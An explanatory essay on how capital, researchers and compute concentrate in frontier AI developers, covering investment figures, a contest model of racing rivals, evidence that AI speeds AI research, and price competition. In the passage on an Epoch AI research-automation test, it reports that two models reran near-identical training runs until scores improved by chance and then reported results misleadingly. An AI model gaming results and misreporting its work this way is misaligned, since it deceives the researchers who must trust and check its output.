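# Concentration of Capital, Talent and Compute in Frontier AI Development and Its Effect on the Rest of the Economy

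## The claim and its five steps

Frontier AI development means building the most capable artificial intelligence models. A handful of companies do most of it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them hope to build superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The work of building frontier models takes money, researchers and computing power ("compute"), and companies have been moving all three into AI quickly since 2022. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI investment for the year at about $1 trillion.

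Some people expect the flow to reinforce itself. In their view, better AI attracts more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute makes better AI, until the AI industry becomes an economy that no longer depends on the rest. Others see an investment boom that can last only while customers pay, profits survive competition and lenders keep lending. The first view combines several claims, so people who agree on how much companies are spending can still disagree about nearly everything after that.

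### From an investor to a chip and back

Suppose a pension fund pays a dollar for a share in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first public share sale, covers both new shares and shares that existing holders want to sell. Anthropic receives the dollar, and can spend it on chips, only if the share is new; otherwise the dollar goes to the shareholder who sold it.

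A dollar that reaches Anthropic may go unspent for a while. By Mowshowitz's reading of the company's S-1 filing, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Payments from customers have covered most of its costs so far. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

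Anthropic will probably spend the dollar on renting chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. They buy reserved time on chips, along with storage and network capacity, but not the buildings, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. Most of these suppliers are *hyperscalers*, companies that own very large data centres and rent out their computing power or use it themselves. The five largest (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024.

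A hyperscaler has to build before it can rent anything out. Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment is called *capital expenditure*, or capex. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs about $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion, or about 68%, goes on computer hardware, and $14 billion goes on everything else, including the building, electrical equipment, construction labour and land.

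Much of the hardware money goes to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, and a gross margin of 74.8%. Only about a quarter of each dollar of sales therefore went on producing the goods, including the work of suppliers such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. The rest covered Nvidia's research, taxes and profit. Nvidia also paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks during the quarter, or 24 cents per dollar of sales, so some investors get money back long before anyone knows whether the chips will earn back their cost.

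In the data centre, the chip is used either for *research compute*, which means running experiments and training new models, or for *inference*, which means running a trained model for customers or for the developer itself. Only inference for customers brings in revenue. Businesses and consumers pay Anthropic, Anthropic pays its next rent bill to the hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler slowly recovers its capex. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute.

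The roles in this circuit overlap a good deal. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, have invested in it, compete with it and buy its models, so some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the companies to which it pays rent. Google and Meta also have frontier developers in-house and can pay for chips with profits from older businesses such as advertising. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capex of the five hyperscalers on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, their *free cash flow* (cash from operations less capex) is negative, and they have to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow, which brings lenders into the circuit.

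### The five steps

The claim that all this ends in a separate AI economy is a chain:

1. Resources (money, skilled people, chips, electricity) move into AI.
2. Within AI, they move to a few frontier developers.
3. Those developers use them to build more capable systems rather than to serve customers.
4. The rest of the economy loses by it.
5. The AI economy stops depending on the rest.

Evidence for one step is often taken as evidence for the next, and usually it isn't.

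Large sums can be invested in AI without most of the money reaching frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but about half of Google's went to its cloud business, which includes outside customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The estimates for Google and Meta are rough. The hyperscalers' 71% is a share of compute owned rather than used, so it gives little indication of how much frontier developers have to work with. Epoch AI expects the share of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow, so the gap between steps 1 and 2 may not last.

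Even if the compute ends up with a few developers, they might use most of it to serve customers. A company that doubles its rented chips because twice as many programmers want its coding tool has grown without putting more effort into superintelligence. Developers' intentions are some evidence of how they divide their chips, but not proof. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Serving customers and building new systems are also hard to separate. When a model writes code for its own developer, the chips are doing inference but the purpose is research, so anyone who counts all inference as customer service will understate the effort that goes into new systems. Revenue from customers also funds later training runs.

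Developers could also put everything into research without leaving anyone else worse off. The claim therefore needs a mechanism by which the rest of the economy loses. The usual one is *crowding out*, in which spending in one part of the economy reduces spending elsewhere by raising interest rates or the prices of scarce inputs, such as memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). They also dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If data centres buy memory faster than the factories can expand, a laptop maker pays more or goes without. The loss is small or absent if the factories keep up, or if the engineers and machines AI developers use would otherwise have been idle.

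Connections to the electricity grid are harder to expand quickly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes West London, where data centres along the M4 motorway took up much of the spare capacity. From 2022, some house builders there learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and electrification also contributed to the shortage. The delay is the same whether the data centres' chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so step 4 can be true even where step 3 is false.

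Marciniak cautions against reading too much into such cases. Capital and grid capacity used for AI are unavailable for other uses at the same time, but that doesn't mean every AI project displaces a better one. Some losses may also be temporary. American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. Many of them failed, but the fibre they had laid became part of the later internet. AI chips age much faster than fibre, so a similar crash in AI would probably leave less usable infrastructure behind.

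Finally, the rest of the economy could lose a great deal and still be indispensable to the AI industry. A data centre can delay a house builder in West London by years while earning all its revenue from human customers. The AI industry currently relies on outsiders at every stage, from the savers and lenders who fund it to the construction crews and chip engineers who do the work and the users who pay for its products. The industry could do without them only if AI systems and robots took over nearly all the work of making chips, electricity and buildings, and AI firms became the main buyers of each other's output. Higher spending alone would not bring this about, because it also depends on what the machines turn out to be able to do.

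### Three meanings of "decoupling"

Writers on the subject use "decoupling" for at least three situations, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

*Two-speed growth* means that AI-related sectors grow fast while the rest of the economy grows slowly or shrinks. Suppose AI-related industries make up 5% of a country's output and grow by 40% in a year, while the other 95% shrinks by 0.5%. Total output still rises by about 1.5%, which looks like an ordinary year. The fast industries can still depend completely on the shrinking ones, for example by selling them everything they make.

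*Self-sufficient AI production*, the situation in step 5, means that AI firms and machines trade with one another and need few human workers or customers. For example, an automated chip factory might buy power from an automated solar farm, which buys its panels from an automated plant, which rents the AI that runs it from the owner of the chips. This doesn't determine who gets the income. If people own the factories, they could live well on the proceeds without working in them.

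*Output detached from welfare* means that total output rises without making most people better off. The research firm Citrini calls this "ghost GDP", as Fortune (2026) reported. In Citrini's scenario, AI raises the output recorded in the national accounts, but the money never circulates among households, because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". Companies adopt AI to protect their profits and lay off office workers. The workers spend less, sales fall, and companies respond with more AI and more layoffs. The layoffs hurt these companies because they still need human customers, so output can rise without improving most people's welfare well before an AI economy is self-sufficient.

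### What the figures measure

A *flow* is an amount per period, such as this year's spending, while a *stock* is the amount that exists at one moment, such as all the chips now installed. Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion is a flow. The bank estimates cumulative AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion, so more than half of the money was spent in a single year. Similarly, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, and over $2 trillion in the four companies' entire history, including spending unrelated to AI.

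Cumulative spending is also an imperfect measure of the stock of chips, because chips wear out or become outdated. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Part of each year's spending therefore replaces old chips instead of adding to the stock. But the stock can keep growing for years after spending levels off.

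To measure that stock, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts every chip into *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled during the year, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old. When the stock grows this fast, a company's share of it can differ noticeably from its share of the compute added that year. In a simple example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. After one year they have 27% of the stock but 30% of the year's additions.

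Comparisons with GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, can also mislead if the investment and the GDP cover different places or periods. Goldman Sachs places $581 billion of the 2026 investment in the United States, which is 1.8% of US GDP. The worldwide $1 trillion is 0.9% of world GDP. Epoch AI also describes nearly $1 trillion of worldwide spending as 3% of US GDP. That is a fair way to convey its size, but it compares worldwide investment with one country's output, and a reader could mistake it for the share of US GDP that goes into AI. Dividing the cumulative $1.8 trillion by a single year of US GDP would give between 5% and 6%, about three times the true annual share.

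The most common figure, the hyperscalers' total capex, is a poor measure of AI investment both worldwide and in the United States. Analysts expect it to be about $794 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates that this is about $200 billion too low for the world, because it leaves out private companies and most of Asia, and about $200 billion too high for the United States, because American companies also build abroad and not all of their capex is for AI. Epoch AI instead estimates American investment by adding up spending on data centre construction, spending on computers above its earlier trend, and an estimate for networking equipment, using government statistics where it can.

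## The case that resources gravitate toward superintelligence

People who expect money, researchers and compute to keep moving toward superintelligence argue that AI developers can turn capital into more capable systems by buying compute. In their view, the developer that gets furthest will gain enormously, so each would lose too much by stopping while its rivals continue. They add that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and that developers put their growing revenue back into that research. If these claims are all true, they explain the first three steps of the chain, from the flow of resources into AI to their use in building new systems.

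Only parts of the argument can be checked today. More compute has so far been observed to produce more capable models, and developers' revenue has grown very fast. There is also some evidence, mostly from one company, that AI speeds up AI research, but the claim that this will continue is a forecast. The size of the prize for reaching superintelligence is also a forecast, as is the claim that developers will keep choosing research over profit. The claim that rivals cannot stop is deduced from their incentives, so it depends on the assumptions about the prize.

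### Turning money into capability

Software companies have traditionally had trouble spending large sums well. Big projects take thousands of people and many years, and extra money often makes them worse, because the hard part is coordinating people and controlling complexity. *Bitter Economics* (Casado, 2025) argues that AI has loosened this limit. Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, starts from "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that the AI methods that make the most direct use of compute win. A fairly small team can therefore build a more powerful system by spending more on data and chips. For a broad class of technical problems, Casado thinks the remaining questions are whether there are enough data and chips, and whether the solution would earn back its cost.

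As an investor, Casado has an interest in startups that can absorb more capital, but he also limits the claim. He writes that AI is often a very inefficient way to solve a problem, and that it works best on tasks that people find hard to specify but whose results they can verify. He expects the pattern to hold only until developers "hit the next wall of complexity".

Rising investment is only one source of growth in AI computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Each year, hardware has also delivered about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. On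 these figures, a developer with a fixed yearly budget could still buy about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. Rising investment accounts for a little under two fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale, although money also pays for the research behind the better algorithms.

How much capability the extra compute adds is less certain. Genewein and colleagues think capabilities could grow anywhere between linearly and exponentially as effective compute grows exponentially. Linear growth would be bad for investors, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the demand for resources. If each equal step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, a developer has to keep multiplying its effective compute to improve at the same rate, and it will want more capital for as long as someone is willing to provide it.

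### How large the prize might be

In an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, the host gave a rough estimate of the value of AI labor. If a gigawatt of chips could do the work of a million office workers who each earn $100,000 a year, that work would be worth $100 billion a year. Patel put the usual cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion. He objected that adding a million software engineers would also lower the price of a software engineer, and said that users, rather than OpenAI and Anthropic, keep most of the value that models now generate. The $100 billion is therefore an upper limit on what AI companies could earn from a gigawatt, and they might earn far less.

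Some investors believe that the race to superintelligence is "the last game", according to *Capital and Industry*, a 2025 essay on investing in AI developers. On this view, the first company to get there could produce all later innovations itself and would never lose its lead, so the only sensible strategy would be to arrive first at any cost. The essay estimated that a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI might return 10 to 20 times its price, compared with 2 to 3 times for a stake in Google, Meta or Microsoft.

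Even if the belief is correct, it doesn't justify investing "at any cost". A 1% chance of a $50 trillion prize is worth $500 billion to a risk-neutral investor, which is less than worldwide AI investment in 2026. The conclusion also assumes that the lead is permanent. If a rival can reach the same capability six months later, the winner gets only six months of monopoly profit.

### Why rivals keep spending

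A simple model called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how a large prize can trap companies into spending, between them, most of what it is worth. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a single prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

If one rival spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. It gains by spending more until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Equal rivals all end up spending the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives

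x = V(n − 1)/n²

for each rival, and V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 50% of V | 25% of V |
| 3 | 22% of V | 67% of V | 11% of V |
| 5 | 16% of V | 80% of V | 4% of V |
| 10 | 9% of V | 90% of V | 1% of V |

In a contest between five rivals for a $10 trillion prize, each spends $1.6 trillion for a one-in-five chance of winning and expects a profit of $400 billion. If one rival alone halves its spending, its chance of winning falls to 11% and its expected profit to about $310 billion. If all five halve their spending, their odds stay the same and each expects a profit of $1.2 trillion. They would all gain from slowing down together, but none would choose to slow down alone. If one rival quits, the remaining four each raise their spending to $1.875 trillion, so total spending falls only from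 $8 trillion to $7.5 trillion.

Anthropic's conduct is consistent with that of a company caught in this contest, but also with that of one that simply wanted to win. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was long wary of taking money from the Middle East but decided to seek capital from the Gulf states because, as *Capital and Industry* quotes him, it is "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without it. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), but Anthropic did not stop developing models.

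The 80% depends on the assumptions, and none of them fits AI development exactly.

- **Equal rivals.** If there are two rivals and one pays twice as much for the same progress, they spend 44% of V between them instead of 50%, and the cheaper one wins two times out of three. In a larger field, rivals with high enough costs stay out altogether.
- **One winner.** The formula also holds if the rivals divide V in proportion to their spending. Spending falls when part of the value goes to everyone regardless. If five rivals are sure of equal shares in half of V and compete only for the other half, they spend 40% of V in total.
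- **Spending raises the odds.** If luck or a good idea counts for more, money buys less. When the odds depend on the square root of spending, the five rivals again spend 40% of V.

The model also assumes that V is known and that every rival can borrow as much as it wants. Real developers have to persuade investors, and much of their compute earns money from customers whether or not they win. The claim that they can't stop is also not quite true. Patel mentioned that OpenAI had halted training for two weeks and that Anthropic was holding back a finished model. But both steps were temporary and meant giving up far less than leaving the race would.

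### AI that speeds up AI research

Competition can keep money flowing into AI, but the flow builds on itself only if AI speeds up AI research. The most direct evidence that it does comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

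METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

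The estimate varies with the method. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

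For the feedback argument, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR said it found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and Anthropic redacted that analysis too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

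Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. Brinsa reports that in August the company published a document saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

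*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly affects the algorithms. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If it is proportional to the square root of each (a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights), tripling it with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and raises this to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelve times.

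Cotra reaches the alarming conclusion that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, doubling the pace of progress takes a ninefold gain in labour, and that gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace as ideas become harder to find. Genewein and colleagues write that a self-improvement loop could make the growth rate itself rise, but that frictions in finite systems usually bend such growth into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where AI research now is on that curve.

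METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that doesn't rely on benchmark trends. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, so the total benefit of AI could be larger. But this was a pilot on a single task, and AI does best on tasks like this one, which have a clear measure of success.

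AI has done badly at the harder task of inventing something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to come up with a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

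Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, then reported the results misleadingly. A human researcher would have to check everything, which reduces the time saved. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still couldn't match it, so carrying out a good idea was a problem as well as finding one. Owen and Bye, who tested only one target method, conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

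The results look better for AI when a human sets the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best human expert attempt to reach the same score. The confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency), and the test did not cover choosing which problem to work on.

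These results are compatible. A researcher who picks a promising question, hands the experiments to an AI and checks the result could work several times faster, even though the AI would fail at the whole job alone. This kind of help is enough to produce the feedback that METR measured. But human researchers are still needed for now, so developers have a reason to compete for them as well as for chips.

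### What developers do with the revenue

Developers increasingly have their own money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue has grown about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold.

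Patel expects developers to put this money into research rather than take it as profit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he estimates that a leading developer uses about 50% of its compute for research, such as testing new designs and data mixtures, 10% for developing the models it releases, and 40% for inference. He says the initial training of Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, a small part of the company's capacity. These figures are an outsider's estimates.

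Patel's reasoning starts from revenue per megawatt. If a megawatt costs a developer $12 million a year and earns $36 million when it serves customers, the developer can cover the cost of all its chips by using one third of them for customers. If better models raise the earnings to $72 million, one sixth is enough. The developer can keep serving customers with one third of its chips and pay the extra profit to shareholders, or it can move the freed chips to research. Patel thinks that executives and boards will "go build AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, because they expect it to be far more profitable than dividends. He calls this view "very non-consensus", since most people expect inference for customers to take up most of the compute.

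As the host pointed out to Patel, higher revenue per megawatt also discourages developers from moving compute to research, because each megawatt moved gives up more income. A developer with 20 gigawatts that raises its research share from 60% to 70% moves 2 gigawatts, and at $100 billion per gigawatt it gives up $200 billion a year, which shareholders might well oppose. Patel's prediction therefore requires the value of research to rise at least as fast as the revenue from customers. One reason it might is that AI contributes to AI research. In the square-root model above, a ninefold gain in labour triples what an extra chip adds to research, so a developer with better AI assistants has more use for experimental compute.

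As evidence that the shift has begun, Patel points out that Anthropic kept adding compute during 2026 while its monthly revenue gains stopped increasing. He infers that a growing share of the new chips was going to research. Weaker demand, lower prices or holding back the best models could also explain this pattern. Patel himself says developers were holding back their best models, and he thinks revenue per megawatt could stall if regulation made this permanent.

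The same revenue lets developers draw compute away from everyone else. Patel says Anthropic can earn as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt, so it can outbid companies that earn less. SpaceX, for example, has rented chips to Anthropic and Google at $25 million or more per megawatt, roughly twice the usual price. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take half of all newly added compute by the end of 2027 and to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028, a far larger share than anyone has measured so far.

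But outbidding others raises the price of compute, which works against the shift to research. Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of the world's compute. In the example above, at a rent of $36 million, half of the chips would have to serve customers to cover the rent on all of them, even with revenue at $72 million. Developers can fund a larger research share from revenue only if their earnings per megawatt rise faster than their rent, and competition may prevent that.

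### What a new entrant would need

A reader commenting on *Capital and Industry* argues that incumbents would keep these advantages even if a small company found a much better method, because they could copy it and run it on more chips. The commenter puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre campus at about $45 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and the construction time at one to two years. During that time, incumbents could reproduce the newcomer's invention on compute they already have. The commenter's example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the technique with o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version in R1, and other developers soon took it up. The commenter expects five-gigawatt campuses, at about $200 billion each, to raise the barrier further.

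For comparison, the essay notes that two prominent newcomers, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, each raised about $2 billion within a year. Each sum is less than 5% of the cost of one such campus. A newcomer can instead rent a gigawatt for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, on Patel's figures, but it still needs credit. Patel explains that a cloud company usually finds its customer before it builds, then borrows against the customer's commitment. Lenders wouldn't trust a commitment of that size from a startup with $2 billion in the bank.

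The barrier looks lower for a newcomer that only wants to train one competitive model. Renting 200 megawatts of compute for two months costs about $330 million to $500 million at usual rates, which a well-funded startup can afford. According to Patel, leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have only 100 to 200 megawatts each in total, and their public models are not far behind. Incumbents use most of their compute to find out what to train, and a newcomer that already knows can skip much of that work. Copying therefore helps small companies as well as large ones. How much it helps them depends on how well incumbents keep their methods secret, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it has methods worth hiding.

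The essay lists other ways a newcomer could enter: a design change that makes large amounts of compute less important, an entirely new approach to AI, or a breakthrough in a neighbouring field such as robotics. The copying argument applies to the first two only if incumbents learn of the invention early enough and can adopt it quickly.

Faster AI research would make secrecy more valuable. Patel suggests that in a rapid takeoff, a developer might keep its best model to itself for six months, using it for research while competitors and customers work with an older one. If the developer were then progressing twice as fast as before, it would achieve in those six months what used to take a year.

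## The case that customers, competition and lenders set limits

People who expect limits on the AI industry mostly accept that developers want to build superintelligence and that compute helps them do it. They doubt that a developer can keep most of its compute for that purpose while it depends on others for financing, chips and revenue. They also expect competition to reduce what a developer stands to gain, and cheap rival models to spread much of the benefit to everyone else. They usually cite railways and telecommunications, where many investors lost their money but the public still had the use of the lines.

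### What a developer owes to outsiders

The ecosystem argument starts from the fact that a frontier developer can't do everything itself. Investors want to see sales before they put in more money. A cloud company that builds a data centre for the developer wants to know that the developer can still pay in five years, and so do the cloud company's lenders. Customers such as banks have to connect a model to their records, check its work and change their own procedures, usually with help from software companies and consultants, who receive part of what the customers spend. All of this pushes a developer to put chips and executives' time into products. An AI company needs more compute for every additional user, whereas a streaming service can show the same film to a million more subscribers at little extra cost.

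Patel's arithmetic for moving chips to research also shows how tight the limit could be. If a megawatt costs r a year to rent and earns m from customers, and a developer has no new capital and no other costs, the largest share of its compute that it can devote to research is

1 − r/m.

In Patel's example, a rent of $12 million leaves two thirds of the $36 million in earnings for research. If competition halves the earnings to $18 million, one third is left. If the rent then also rises to $18 million, nothing is left for research unless investors pay for it.

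Customers, competition and lenders have so far done little to limit Anthropic, but that could change quickly. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the first quarter's $4.7 billion, and that the company reported its first operating profit. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so quarterly growth slowed from 147% to 45%. Mowshowitz puts the adjusted operating margin for that quarter at 11% and the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic owes that money regardless of sales, while its customers can leave at any time.

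If Anthropic had to pay the $800 billion in equal parts over five years (the real schedule will differ), it would owe $160 billion a year. If compute spending stayed at the second quarter's share of revenue, Anthropic would need about $330 billion of revenue a year, five times the third-quarter rate. It would reach that level in a little over a year if revenue grew 45% a quarter, in more than two years at 20%, and in more than four at 10%. Its $131 billion in cash would cover less than one year's payments.

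Those who expect concentration to continue reply that outsiders have little say over what a developer does with its chips. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the founders organised, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint a majority of the board, although Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. An investor who dislikes the research budget can sell but can't outvote the founders. Google and Meta depend even less on AI customers because they have advertising profits. Serving customers also helps research, since programmers who accept or correct a model's code produce data for training the next one.

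Even with 50.1% of the votes, the founders will need more capital if sales disappoint, and whoever provides it can set conditions.

A slowdown in revenue would show which side is right. A developer that depends on its ecosystem would move chips from research to paying customers, while one that doesn't would protect research and raise money or drop products instead. Anthropic's third quarter was a poor test, because growth of 45% in three months put little pressure on the company to choose between research and customers. Once its shares trade publicly, its quarterly accounts should make its response to the next slowdown easier to see, since listed American companies usually report research spending separately from the cost of serving customers.

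### If every developer sells the same thing

The zero-profit argument is about how much customers will pay. It concludes that developers could build superintelligence and still earn almost nothing from it, and it has four premises:

1. Rivals can get the same chips and much the same training data.
2. AI that improves its own software eventually gives them all about equally good software.
3. No rival stays ahead long enough to earn large monopoly profits or shut the others out.
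4. Customers can switch easily.

If all four hold, a developer that charges more than its costs loses its customers to a competitor. Its product can be indispensable, like grain or tap water, and still earn no unusual profit. The profit goes to the owners of things that rivals can't copy, such as chip factories, power stations, land and private data. In the contest model, V is then smaller and developers have less reason to spend.

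The argument needs a correction, because developers have to pay for research as well as for running their models. If prices covered only the running cost, no developer would recover what it spent on research. Some would stop training new models or close, and the survivors could then raise prices until they covered both costs. The likely result is a few developers with ordinary profits, which would disappoint investors but leave the industry as concentrated as before.

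Prices have fallen. Developers charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 a year. For example, a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. If prices fall by a factor of 10 a year, a developer that sells a model at three times its running cost, and can't reduce that cost, has no margin left within six months.

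But prices have held up better for the best models than for the small ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model only a month old, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens read and from $6 to $1.20 per million written. Without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart. OpenAI's flagship, Sol, cost $5 and $30, the same as its predecessor, and Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 5.

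After the cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue, which may be possible. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that the price war is raising demand even if it hurts margins. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) describes mid-tier models with 90% of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the cost. If every customer switched to such models, a 25-fold rise in volume would still leave revenue about four times as high.

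*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices had tumbled by October, while *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that rents for AI chips rose during the year. This roughly fits the zero-profit argument, in which competition lowers the price of the product and the owners of the scarce input collect more. It doesn't prove that margins are shrinking, though, because better software can produce more tokens from the same chip.

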